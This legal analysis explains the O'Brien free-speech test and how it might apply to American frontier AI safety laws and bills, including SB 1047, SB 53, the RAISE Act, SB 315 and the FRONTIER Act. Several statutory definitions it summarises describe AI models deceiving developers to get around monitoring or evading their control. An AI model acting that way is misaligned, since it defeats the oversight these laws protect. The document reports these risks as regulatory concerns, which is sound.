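# How the O'Brien Test Applies to Frontier AI Safety Duties

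## The O'Brien test and how the Supreme Court applies it

The O'Brien test is the standard American courts use when a law aimed at conduct also burdens speech. It comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. Roughly, a court asks whether the government has a good enough reason for the law that is unrelated to suppressing speech, and whether the law restricts much more speech than that reason requires.

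Some American legislatures have passed or considered safety duties for developers of frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest current capability. These duties legally require a developer to test its model, to keep the ability to shut it down, or to adopt and follow a written plan for severe risks. A developer could object that such a duty restricts speech because writing code and releasing a model that produces text are forms of expression. No court appears to have ruled on that objection under O'Brien, so any answer has to start from how the Supreme Court has applied the test in other disputes, over draft cards, rock concerts, tents in a park and a video app.

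### Levels of review

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends the bar to the states, so a California statute faces the same free-speech limits as a federal one. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) that those limits allow some regulation. How much they allow depends on how strictly a court reviews the law.

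Courts review ordinary economic regulation under the most lenient standard, rational-basis review, which upholds a law if it bears a reasonable relation to a legitimate aim. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny lies between the two and requires an important or substantial interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. O'Brien is one form of intermediate scrutiny. Lawyers argue hard over which level applies because the answer often settles the case.

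The level of scrutiny depends mostly on whether the law is content-based. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court drew on its 2015 decision in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* to describe two kinds of content-based law. The first kind singles out speech by topic or message in its text. For example, a ban on picketing outside homes that exempts peaceful labor picketing is content-based because a police officer has to know what the picketers are complaining about before making an arrest. The second kind has text that looks neutral, but the government either cannot justify the law without referring to what the speech says or adopted it because it disagreed with the message. Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws and intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws, which burden speech for reasons that do not depend on what anyone says.

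Some laws burden speech only as a side effect of regulating something else. Lawyers call this an incidental burden, and governments often argue that a law falls in this category because it leads to the gentler test. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a Texas law that makes certain sexually explicit websites check their users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law only incidentally burdened what adults have a right to see, and upheld it. Nine months later, in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Court considered Colorado's ban on licensed counselors practicing conversion therapy on minors, which the state defended as a rule about professional conduct. The Court voted 8–1 to reject that defense as applied to a counselor who only talks to clients, and called for strict scrutiny, as the law firm Haynes Boone reported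 in *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026). So a legislature cannot secure the O'Brien test simply by labeling speech as conduct when the law controls which views the speaker may express.

In an as-applied challenge, a person argues that a law is invalid as applied to them. In a facial challenge, they argue that the law is invalid in general, which is a broader request and harder to prove. Courts are somewhat more open to facial challenges in free-speech cases than in other fields. A Supreme Court opinion excerpted in Oregon State University's *Speech and Expression* explains why: a broadly written statute may frighten people out of speaking merely by being on the books, so even a person whose own conduct the government could punish may sometimes challenge it. The same opinion warns that this exception could swallow the rule.

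### The draft card

One morning in March 1966, David Paul O'Brien and three companions stood outside the courthouse in South Boston and burned their registration certificates from the Selective Service, the federal draft agency. People in the crowd attacked them. An FBI agent got O'Brien inside, where O'Brien said that he had burned his certificate because of his beliefs and had known he was breaking federal law. At trial he told the jury that he wanted other people to reconsider their positions on the draft and the armed forces.

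Congress created this crime in 1965 by amending a 1948 statute to ban knowingly destroying or mutilating a draft certificate. The statute already punished anyone who forged or altered one, and regulations already required men to carry theirs at all times. The federal appeals court thought that, given the carrying rule, the amendment only singled out protesters, and held it unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, seven to one, and reinstated the trial court's judgment.

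Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for the Court, reasoned that a ban on destroying draft cards no more abridges speech on its face than a ban on destroying driver's licenses, since it applies in private as well as in public. He also rejected the idea that conduct becomes speech whenever a person intends it to express an idea. But he assumed for the sake of argument that O'Brien's act was expressive enough to involve the First Amendment, and held that a law regulating such conduct is still constitutional if it meets four requirements. The law must be within the government's constitutional power. It must further an important or substantial interest. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing free expression. And the incidental restriction on speech must be "no greater than is essential" to furthering the interest.

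Warren easily found the first requirement met. Congress may raise armies, so it may register the men who could serve and issue certificates to keep track of them.

Warren spent longer on the second requirement, because O'Brien had argued that a draft card was only a notice that a man could throw away once he had read it. Warren answered with a list of the card's uses. It proves that its holder has registered, and in a national emergency it helps officials quickly determine whether he is fit for induction. It carries his Selective Service number and his local board's address, which simplifies correspondence, and it reminds him to report a change of address. Destroying cards also makes forged ones harder to trace. Most of these uses are administrative conveniences, but Warren found them sufficient because they served the nation's "vital interest" in an efficient system for raising armies.

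On the third requirement, Warren found that both the government's interest and the law's operation concerned only the noncommunicative side of what O'Brien did. The draft system lost a usable card, and would have lost it even if O'Brien had burned it without meaning to express anything. Warren contrasted *Stromberg v. California*, a 1931 case in which the Court struck down a law against displaying a flag as a sign of opposition to organized government. There, the harm California wanted to prevent came from the message itself. On the fourth requirement, he could think of no means that would protect the cards more precisely than a ban on destroying them. The carrying rule did not make the ban redundant, because a man who burned someone else's card would break only the 1965 law.

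O'Brien also argued that Congress had passed the amendment to suppress dissent, and critics return to this part of the case. There was evidence for his claim. Committees in both houses had complained in their reports of people who destroyed their cards in open defiance of the government, and Kenneth Karst's encyclopedia entry *O'Brien, United States v.* describes the amendment as clearly aimed at antiwar protest, based on its history. Warren declined to strike the law down on that basis. He wrote that one legislator's reasons for making a speech are not necessarily the reasons scores of others vote for a bill. Only three members had spoken to the substance of this bill, which then passed the House 393 to 1. Warren also reasoned that if the Court voided the law over those speeches, Congress could pass the same text again with a "wiser" speech. He added that the committees had also worried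 in the same reports that mass destruction of cards would disrupt the draft.

Justice John Marshall Harlan joined the opinion but wrote that a law meeting all four requirements could still face a First Amendment claim in rare cases. He had in mind an incidental restriction that in practice keeps a speaker from reaching a significant audience that the speaker could not lawfully reach in another way. O'Brien was plainly not in that position, since he could have denounced the draft by many other means. Justice William O. Douglas, the lone dissenter, wanted the Court to decide first whether Congress could draft anyone without declaring war.

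### The bandshell

In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court made clear that *O'Brien*'s words "no greater than is essential" are less demanding than they sound.

Rock Against Racism put on a yearly program of speeches and rock music at a bandshell in New York's Central Park. The bandshell is near the apartments of Central Park West and the Sheep Meadow, which the city had set aside for quiet recreation, and noise complaints accumulated. At the 1984 concert, the organizers ignored repeated warnings about volume until someone cut the power, and the audience turned abusive. Other performers had weak equipment or technicians who did not know the space, and their crowds grew unruly because they could not hear properly. In 1986 the city addressed both problems with a rule requiring everyone who performed at the bandshell to use a sound system and technician that the city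 supplied.

Music is protected expression, so the case was about speech itself, and the Court applied the test for restrictions on the time, place or manner of speech instead of O'Brien's four requirements. Such a restriction must be content-neutral, be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, and leave open ample alternative channels for communicating the same thing.

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that a rule's neutrality depends mainly on whether the government adopted it because it disagrees with a message, and that "the government's purpose is the controlling consideration." The city's aim of controlling noise had nothing to do with content. Its other aim, good sound, was a harder question because Rock Against Racism argued that a bureaucrat's idea of good sound is a judgment about art. Kennedy conceded that a city which imposed its own taste in sound mixing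 would raise serious First Amendment concerns. This city had not done so, since the trial judge had found that the technician deferred to performers on the mix and conferred with them before turning anything down.

That sentence about purpose seems at first to conflict with Warren's refusal to look into motives. The two are consistent if "purpose" means the justification the government offers for a law and can support with evidence, and "motive" means what legislators were thinking. Kennedy roughly followed this distinction when he read the city's stated goals and checked them against what its technician did. The distinction is still blurry. The Court said in TikTok that a neutral-looking law counts as content-based if the government adopted it because it disagreed with the message, which does not make the distinction clearer.

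Rock Against Racism also challenged the rule on its face, arguing that nothing in the text stopped officials from giving bad sound to performers whose message they disliked. Kennedy doubted that the group could bring a facial challenge, since earlier successful ones had generally involved licensing schemes that let officials permit or forbid speech as they pleased. Even so, he thought the rule's stated goals forbade such abuse and the city's own practice narrowed the rule further. Courts hearing a facial challenge must consider how the enforcing agency interprets and applies its rule, so a loosely worded rule can survive if the agency applies it narrowly.

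The appeals court had struck the rule down because the city had not shown that it was the least intrusive way to keep the volume down. The city could, for instance, have told the group's own technician to stay under a set level or installed a device that limited the volume. Kennedy held that the appeals court had applied the wrong test. A content-neutral rule is narrowly tailored if it promotes a substantial interest that the government would achieve less effectively without it, and if it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It "need not be the least restrictive or least intrusive means." It also did not matter that Rock Against Racism's own concerts had always been loud enough, because a court judges the rule against the whole problem the government faces, across everyone who uses the bandshell, rather than against one performer's case.

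The standard does have some force. Kennedy's example of a rule that would fail was a total ban on handing out leaflets, which would suppress much speech that causes no litter or fraud. He also said the challengers' argument would have had considerable force if the city's technician had interfered with the quality of sound performers wanted, but the trial judge had found after five days of testimony that the technician did not. The city won on tailoring partly because the factual record supported it.

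The Court addressed the last requirement in one paragraph. The concerts continued at a lower volume, with their content unchanged. A smaller potential audience did not count against the city because nobody had shown that the remaining ways of reaching people were inadequate.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by two colleagues, dissented in *Ward* and accused the majority of replacing scrutiny with "mandatory deference." He argued that if a rule need only work better than no rule, a city could defend even the leaflet ban as the most effective way to prevent litter. Kennedy answered that the "substantially more speech than necessary" clause would still rule out such a ban. The two sides disagreed about how much that clause would restrain governments in practice, and governments have lost some later cases. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court struck down a state law partly because the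 state had not considered less restrictive measures that other places had used successfully.

### How the two tests relate

O'Brien concerned conduct that conveyed a message, while Ward concerned a limit on the volume of pure expression. In *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), five years before Ward, the U.S. Supreme Court had considered whether these two kinds of cases call for different tests.

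The National Park Service had given the group a permit for a winter demonstration about homelessness in Washington, with tents in Lafayette Park and on the Mall. It refused to let the demonstrators sleep in the tents because its regulations banned camping in both places. Sleeping there was arguably the message, and the ban was arguably both a limit on the manner of a demonstration and a regulation of conduct with an incidental effect on speech. The Court assumed without deciding that the sleeping was expressive, and upheld the ban under both tests. Justice Byron White wrote that the O'Brien standard "in the last analysis is little, if any, different" from the one for time, place or manner restrictions.

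White explained why in a footnote. The government may impose a reasonable time, place or manner limit even where it directly restricts spoken or written words, and White thought it would be odd to demand more of the government when it regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. Marshall dissented in this case too. He agreed that there was no substantial difference between the tests, but he objected that the majority had applied them too weakly.

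Clark is therefore the reason Ward's tailoring rule also applies under O'Brien. The appeals court in Ward had based its least-intrusive-means rule on O'Brien's fourth requirement, and Kennedy cited Clark to show that O'Brien had never required the least intrusive means. In Clark, White had also rejected a list of less restrictive alternatives, such as smaller or shorter demonstrations, because they reflected only a disagreement with the Park Service about how much protection the parks needed. He wrote that neither O'Brien nor the time, place, or manner test lets judges replace the Park Service as manager of the parks.

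The tests still differ in wording. O'Brien includes the government's constitutional power, which the time, place or manner test assumes. O'Brien omits Ward's requirement of alternative channels, although Harlan's reservation partly addresses that concern in extreme cases. The government normally has to justify a restriction on speech, but under Clark, a person who claims that conduct is expressive must first show that the First Amendment applies to it.

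### TikTok

The most useful recent application is *TikTok*, because it involves a technology company, a predicted harm, and a law that regulates a business arrangement without referring to any message. In 2024 Congress passed a statute that barred companies in the United States from distributing, maintaining or updating the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control of the American operation. The ban was to begin on January 19, 2025. TikTok and a group of its users sued. The U.S. Supreme Court heard argument on January 10 and ruled unanimously for the government a week later, in an unsigned opinion.

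The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. The statute regulated who could own and control a company, and TikTok could cite no case in which the Court had treated such a rule as a direct regulation of expression. TikTok's better argument was that a law aimed at something nonexpressive can still trigger First Amendment review if it disproportionately burdens people engaged in speech. The Court accepted that an effective ban on a platform with 170 million American users burdens those users more than trivially, but it admitted that it had never laid down a clear framework for such cases. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that the First Amendment applied. The unresolved question matters to anyone regulating a technology company, because a court may never apply the O'Brien test to a law about corporate structure or engineering practice if it decides that the law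 affects no speech interest.

The Court next considered whether the statute was content neutral. On its face, the statute applied because of foreign control, and TikTok could not have avoided it by changing what appeared on the app. The government justified the law by arguing that China could use ByteDance to collect sensitive data on TikTok's American users, a concern unrelated to what their videos say. TikTok objected that Congress had singled it out by name. Courts are suspicious of laws that single out a speaker, since they can be a way of regulating content indirectly, but the justices found that TikTok's scale and its exposure to a foreign adversary justified treating it differently.

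The harder objection was that the government also feared China would secretly manipulate the app's recommendations, which is close to a concern about content. The Court did not decide whether this second justification was content-based, or what standard applies to a law with mixed justifications. It found that Congress would have passed the law because of the data concerns alone, citing a House report that focused overwhelmingly on data. Justice Neil Gorsuch had serious reservations about calling the law content-neutral, writing that one man's covert manipulation is another's "editorial discretion." He still voted to uphold the law because he thought the data interest was compelling and the remedy suited to it.

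So the Court upheld the law based on the government's interest in keeping Americans' data away from a foreign adversary. TikTok did not deny that this interest was important, but argued that the harm was unlikely because China had better ways of spying. The justices replied that courts owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions, a rule from the *Turner Broadcasting* cases of the 1990s, and that a prediction need only be a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. The government did not have to show that China had already used TikTok to spy. That is a generous standard for a harm that has not happened yet, though the Court also relied on the special respect it gives the government's judgment in national security and foreign affairs.

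TikTok also argued that the statute was underinclusive because it did not cover other apps that collect as much data. Underinclusiveness can be a sign that the government's stated reason is not the real one, and the Court treated it that way in a 2011 case about a restriction on video games. In TikTok's case, the Court answered that the First Amendment has no freestanding rule against underinclusive laws, that a government may address one part of a problem at a time, and that Congress had a good reason to begin with TikTok.

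The Court applied Ward almost phrase by phrase on fit. It found that the ban directly served the government's data interest and was conditional, since a sale would end it. The Court rejected TikTok's proposed alternatives, including disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing, because the government need not choose the least restrictive means and has "latitude" in designing a solution. Gorsuch considered some of the alternatives and found them inadequate. For instance, warning users would not protect the people in their contact lists who had never agreed to share anything. He also gave weight to the years that officials had spent negotiating with the company before Congress acted. The unsigned opinion has no separate discussion of alternative channels.

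The justices deliberately left the reach of *TikTok* uncertain. They stressed the "inherent narrowness" of the holding and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own inquiry. Much of their deference rested on the involvement of a foreign adversary and on Congress's role in national security, and a state legislature writing safety rules for domestic companies cannot easily rely on either. But the method does carry over. A court looks for a neutral reason that can support the law by itself, asks whether the prediction behind it is reasonable, and does not require the least restrictive means.

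### The test in order

A challenger must first show that the law burdens speech, or conduct that is expressive enough to count, or at least falls disproportionately on people engaged in speech. If a court finds or assumes this much, it then asks the following:

1. **Power.** Does the Constitution allow this government to regulate the subject?
2. **Interest.** Does the law further an important or substantial interest? When the harm lies in the future, the legislature's prediction must be a reasonable inference from substantial evidence.
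3. **Unrelated to suppressing expression.** Can the government justify the law without referring to what anyone says? If it cannot, or if the text singles out speech by topic or message, the court turns to strict scrutiny.
4. **Narrow tailoring.** Would the government achieve its aim less effectively without the law, and does the law avoid burdening substantially more speech than necessary? It need not be the least restrictive means.
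5. **Ample alternative channels.** Can the speaker still reach an audience adequately in other ways? This requirement comes from the time, place or manner cases. O'Brien's own list does not include it, so a court reviewing a conduct law may fold it into tailoring or reserve it for the extreme case Harlan described.

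## What frontier AI safety laws and bills require of developers

How O'Brien applies to a safety duty depends on what the law requires a developer to do. Legislators have often written statutes that regulate both a company's engineering, such as by ordering it to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and its words, such as by ordering it to publish the results. The duties in the main American laws and bills fall into five kinds: running tests, adopting and following a safety protocol, publishing or reporting information, obtaining approval before release, and keeping or using a shutdown capability.

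Annual audits belong with the protocol duties, because the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has done what its protocol and the law require. Publishing the auditor's report is a publication duty. Whistleblower protections, which several of these laws contain, fall outside all five kinds of duty because they govern how a company treats its employees.

### How a company builds and releases a frontier model

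A frontier model consists mainly of model weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train one, a developer runs large amounts of text and other data through the model while software adjusts the weights a little at a time. Further training improves the model at particular tasks, such as answering questions or writing code. Training takes a huge amount of computation, so legislators usually define a frontier model by a compute threshold, most often 10^26 operations. Before release, the developer's staff and sometimes outside evaluators test what the model can do, such as by asking it to plan a cyberattack, and check whether its safeguards hold. The developer may then offer the model through an app or a paid service while keeping the weights on computers it controls. It may instead release an open-weight model by publishing the weights, but it cannot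 recall the copies afterward. Many developers also use a model internally before releasing it, and the recent laws cover that use too.

### SB 1047, the vetoed California bill

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, never became law, but it is still the fullest statement of what a legislature might demand. It concerned "critical harm," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from certain cyberattacks or from a model acting criminally with little human oversight, as well as other harms of similar gravity.

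Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol. The protocol would have needed to identify a testing procedure and describe when the developer would order a shutdown, in terms specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had complied. The developer would also have had to put senior staff in charge of following the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and show the full text to the state's Attorney General on request.

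More duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. That ban is the closest SB 1047 came to requiring approval, but the developer judged the risk itself and did not need an official to sign off. The Attorney General could sue if the developer judged badly.

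After release, the developer had to review its protocol and hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted audit report, and send the Attorney General a compliance statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

A first violation could cost a developer up to 10 percent of the price of the computing power used in training, and a later one up to 30 percent. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations by a developer, the Attorney General's main options were to ask a court for an injunction or damages.

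SB 1047 also set a standard of conduct that did not depend on the developer's promises. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider the quality of the developer's protocol and compare it with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer that fully followed a weak protocol could therefore still have lost in court.

Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone was using them in high-risk settings. He then convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Staff of a State Assembly committee described the next bill, SB 53, as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations and as "much narrower than its predecessor."

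### SB 53, the first law in force

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. It is still the only one of the three state laws in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that it intended to create more transparency and that collective safety would depend partly on the developers.

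A large developer must write, follow and publish a safety protocol, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They normally have 15 days to do so, but they must report an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. The penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

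SB 53's most demanding rule is that a large developer must comply with its own framework. The law does not bar developers from releasing dangerous models, but a large developer breaks it by skipping a test that its framework promises before every release. Skipping a test that the framework never mentions probably isn't a violation. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise less, although the developer must publish its framework for customers, journalists and regulators to read, and the framework must cover topics listed in the statute.

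### The RAISE Act, as New York rewrote it

New York started with a bill closer to SB 1047 but ended up following California's approach. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act on December 19, 2025, and signed the amendment containing them on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the entire original article, and the new text contains no bar on deployment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and lowers the fines.

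The amended law appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk is essentially California's, which Illinois later adopted. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. Information that a model outputs does not count if it is already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

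A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, its measures for reducing the risks it finds, its use of outside evaluators, its security for unreleased weights, and its handling of models that circumvent oversight inside the company. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these topics, while Illinois requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. The developer must review the framework yearly and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

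Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, but every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. The basic report includes details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a reasonable statement made in good faith does not violate the law.

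Developers must report incidents to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law exempts both kinds of report from public-records requests, so much of what developers must disclose goes to the agency and never reaches the public.

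The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty clause names only large developers, though smaller ones also have duties to publish and report. The law bars private lawsuits over violations. It also has a severability clause, so a court that struck down one duty would normally leave the others in force.

### SB 315 and its annual audits

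Illinois enacted the third state law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, and note that no other state had required an independent audit of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, gives the date as July 7 and reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with some duties starting a year later.

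The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, mostly resembles the California and New York laws. It requires a similar framework, transparency reports and internal-risk summaries, and it prohibits misleading statements. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The framework duty begins on January 1, 2028, and the audit duty begins the same day, but a company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days.

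Each year, a large developer must pay an independent third party to audit its compliance. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer can insist that the auditor read them at the developer's premises and take no notes. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

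The audit covers only whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe enough to release or whether the developer chose sensible thresholds, so a developer with a permissive framework could pass.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, a large developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can sue. A developer can also comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent, but that standard must include comparable audits.

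### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

A federal bill could displace much of this. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked together on a broader draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described in June. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that on July 23, 2026, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, which was by then called the Great American AI Act.

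The bill has not become law. The latest action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. The bill's text may also change. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

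As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, with duties that accumulate as a company grows. Every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would also register, publish and follow a framework, and undergo an annual compliance audit. These duties resemble those in Illinois law, but the bill would also direct the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could no longer decide by itself how little to commit to.

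Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no duty to wait for the verifier's approval before releasing a model.

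The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict its work on the model, including internal use. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

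Violating an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per day, and a willful violation would be a crime. Breaching the bill's other duties could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. The U.S. Attorney General could enforce those duties, along with any state attorneys general who opted in.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause is aimed at. The June draft proposed to preempt state laws for three years, while the summary of the July bill gives no end date.

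### The duties compared

| Law or bill | Run tests | Adopt and follow a protocol | Publish or report | Obtain approval before release | Keep or use a shutdown capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California; vetoed 2024) | Yes, before release | Yes, with annual audit | Protocol, audit report, compliance statements, incidents | No, but a ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes, before training |
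| SB 53 (California; in force since January 2026) | Only through the developer's own protocol | Yes | Protocol, transparency reports, internal-risk summaries, incidents | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York; from January 2027) | Only through the developer's own protocol | Yes | As in California, plus an ownership and contact filing | No, but a large developer may not operate without that filing | No |
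| SB 315 (Illinois; from January 2027, protocol and audits from 2028) | Only through the developer's own protocol | Yes, with annual audit | As in New York, plus the audit report | No, but the same filing rule | No |
| FRONTIER Act (federal; pending) | Through the protocol, subject to federal minimums | Yes, with annual audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Protocol, transparency reports, audit report, incidents, registration | No | Must obey emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model |

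Enacted state law therefore mainly requires protocols and disclosure, and Illinois adds audits. This complicates any use of O'Brien, because a direct order to test a model or build a shutdown switch most resembles the regulation of conduct that Warren had in mind. Among these laws and bills, only the bill that Newsom vetoed contains such orders. A developer that sued over an enacted law today would more likely object to having to write and publish something, and a court might well decide that claim under a different doctrine.

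The New York and Illinois filing rule is the hardest duty to classify. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. Operating without filing is illegal, as it would be without a license, but the rule works more like a business registration than an approval. The statement mostly covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither statute expressly lets officials reject it because they think a model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

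Only bills such as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would impose a real approval requirement. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that the bill, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy program for testing before putting them on the market.

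The three state laws also impose no direct shutdown duty. A large developer could still create such a duty indirectly by promising in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions. The state could then penalize the developer for breaking that promise, but the developer would have chosen the conditions.

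## Whether building or releasing a model counts as speech

The O'Brien test applies only if a law burdens expression. A developer challenging a safety duty could base a speech claim on its choices in training the model, the model's weights, the model's outputs, or the interests of people who read those outputs or use the model to write. A court could accept one of these claims and reject the rest, and different duties raise different claims. For instance, an order not to publish a model's weights raises the claim about weights, while a rule that a chatbot must refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen raises the claim about outputs.

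### The Spence test

Courts treat a newspaper article as speech without applying a test, but to decide whether conduct counts as speech, they usually apply the one from *Spence v. Washington* (1974). A college student in Seattle hung an American flag upside down from an apartment window, with a peace symbol taped to it, to protest the invasion of Cambodia and the killings at Kent State University. The Supreme Court treated the display as expression because the student intended to convey a particular message and people who saw the flag were very likely to understand it. It then reversed the student's conviction under a state flag law.

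Two later cases changed how much the test demands, in opposite directions. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Court protected the organizers of a parade that had no single theme, reasoning that a First Amendment limited to particularized messages would not cover Jackson Pollock's paintings. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), some law schools had kept military recruiters at a distance to show disapproval of a military policy. The Court found this conduct not inherently expressive, since an onlooker would not know why the recruiters were elsewhere unless the school explained. A developer therefore cannot turn an engineering decision into speech just by explaining what it means.

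### Training choices

The best argument that training is expressive comes from the law on editing. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts, and the trade group NetChoice challenged both. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts on a procedural point, but Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also advised them that a platform is making something expressive when it selects and ranks other people's posts under its own standards. As Kosseff reports, Kagan wrote that platforms receive First Amendment protection "to the extent" that they create expressive products. *In NetChoice Cases Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, stresses that a government with a valid interest may still regulate such curation.

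In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) extends the idea to AI. A developer decides what text its model learns from, what behavior to reward and what the model should refuse to do, and Barthold considers these editorial choices as expressive as a newspaper editor's. The paper's most persuasive example is from early 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People were angry at Google because they thought the pictures reflected opinions Google had built into the system.

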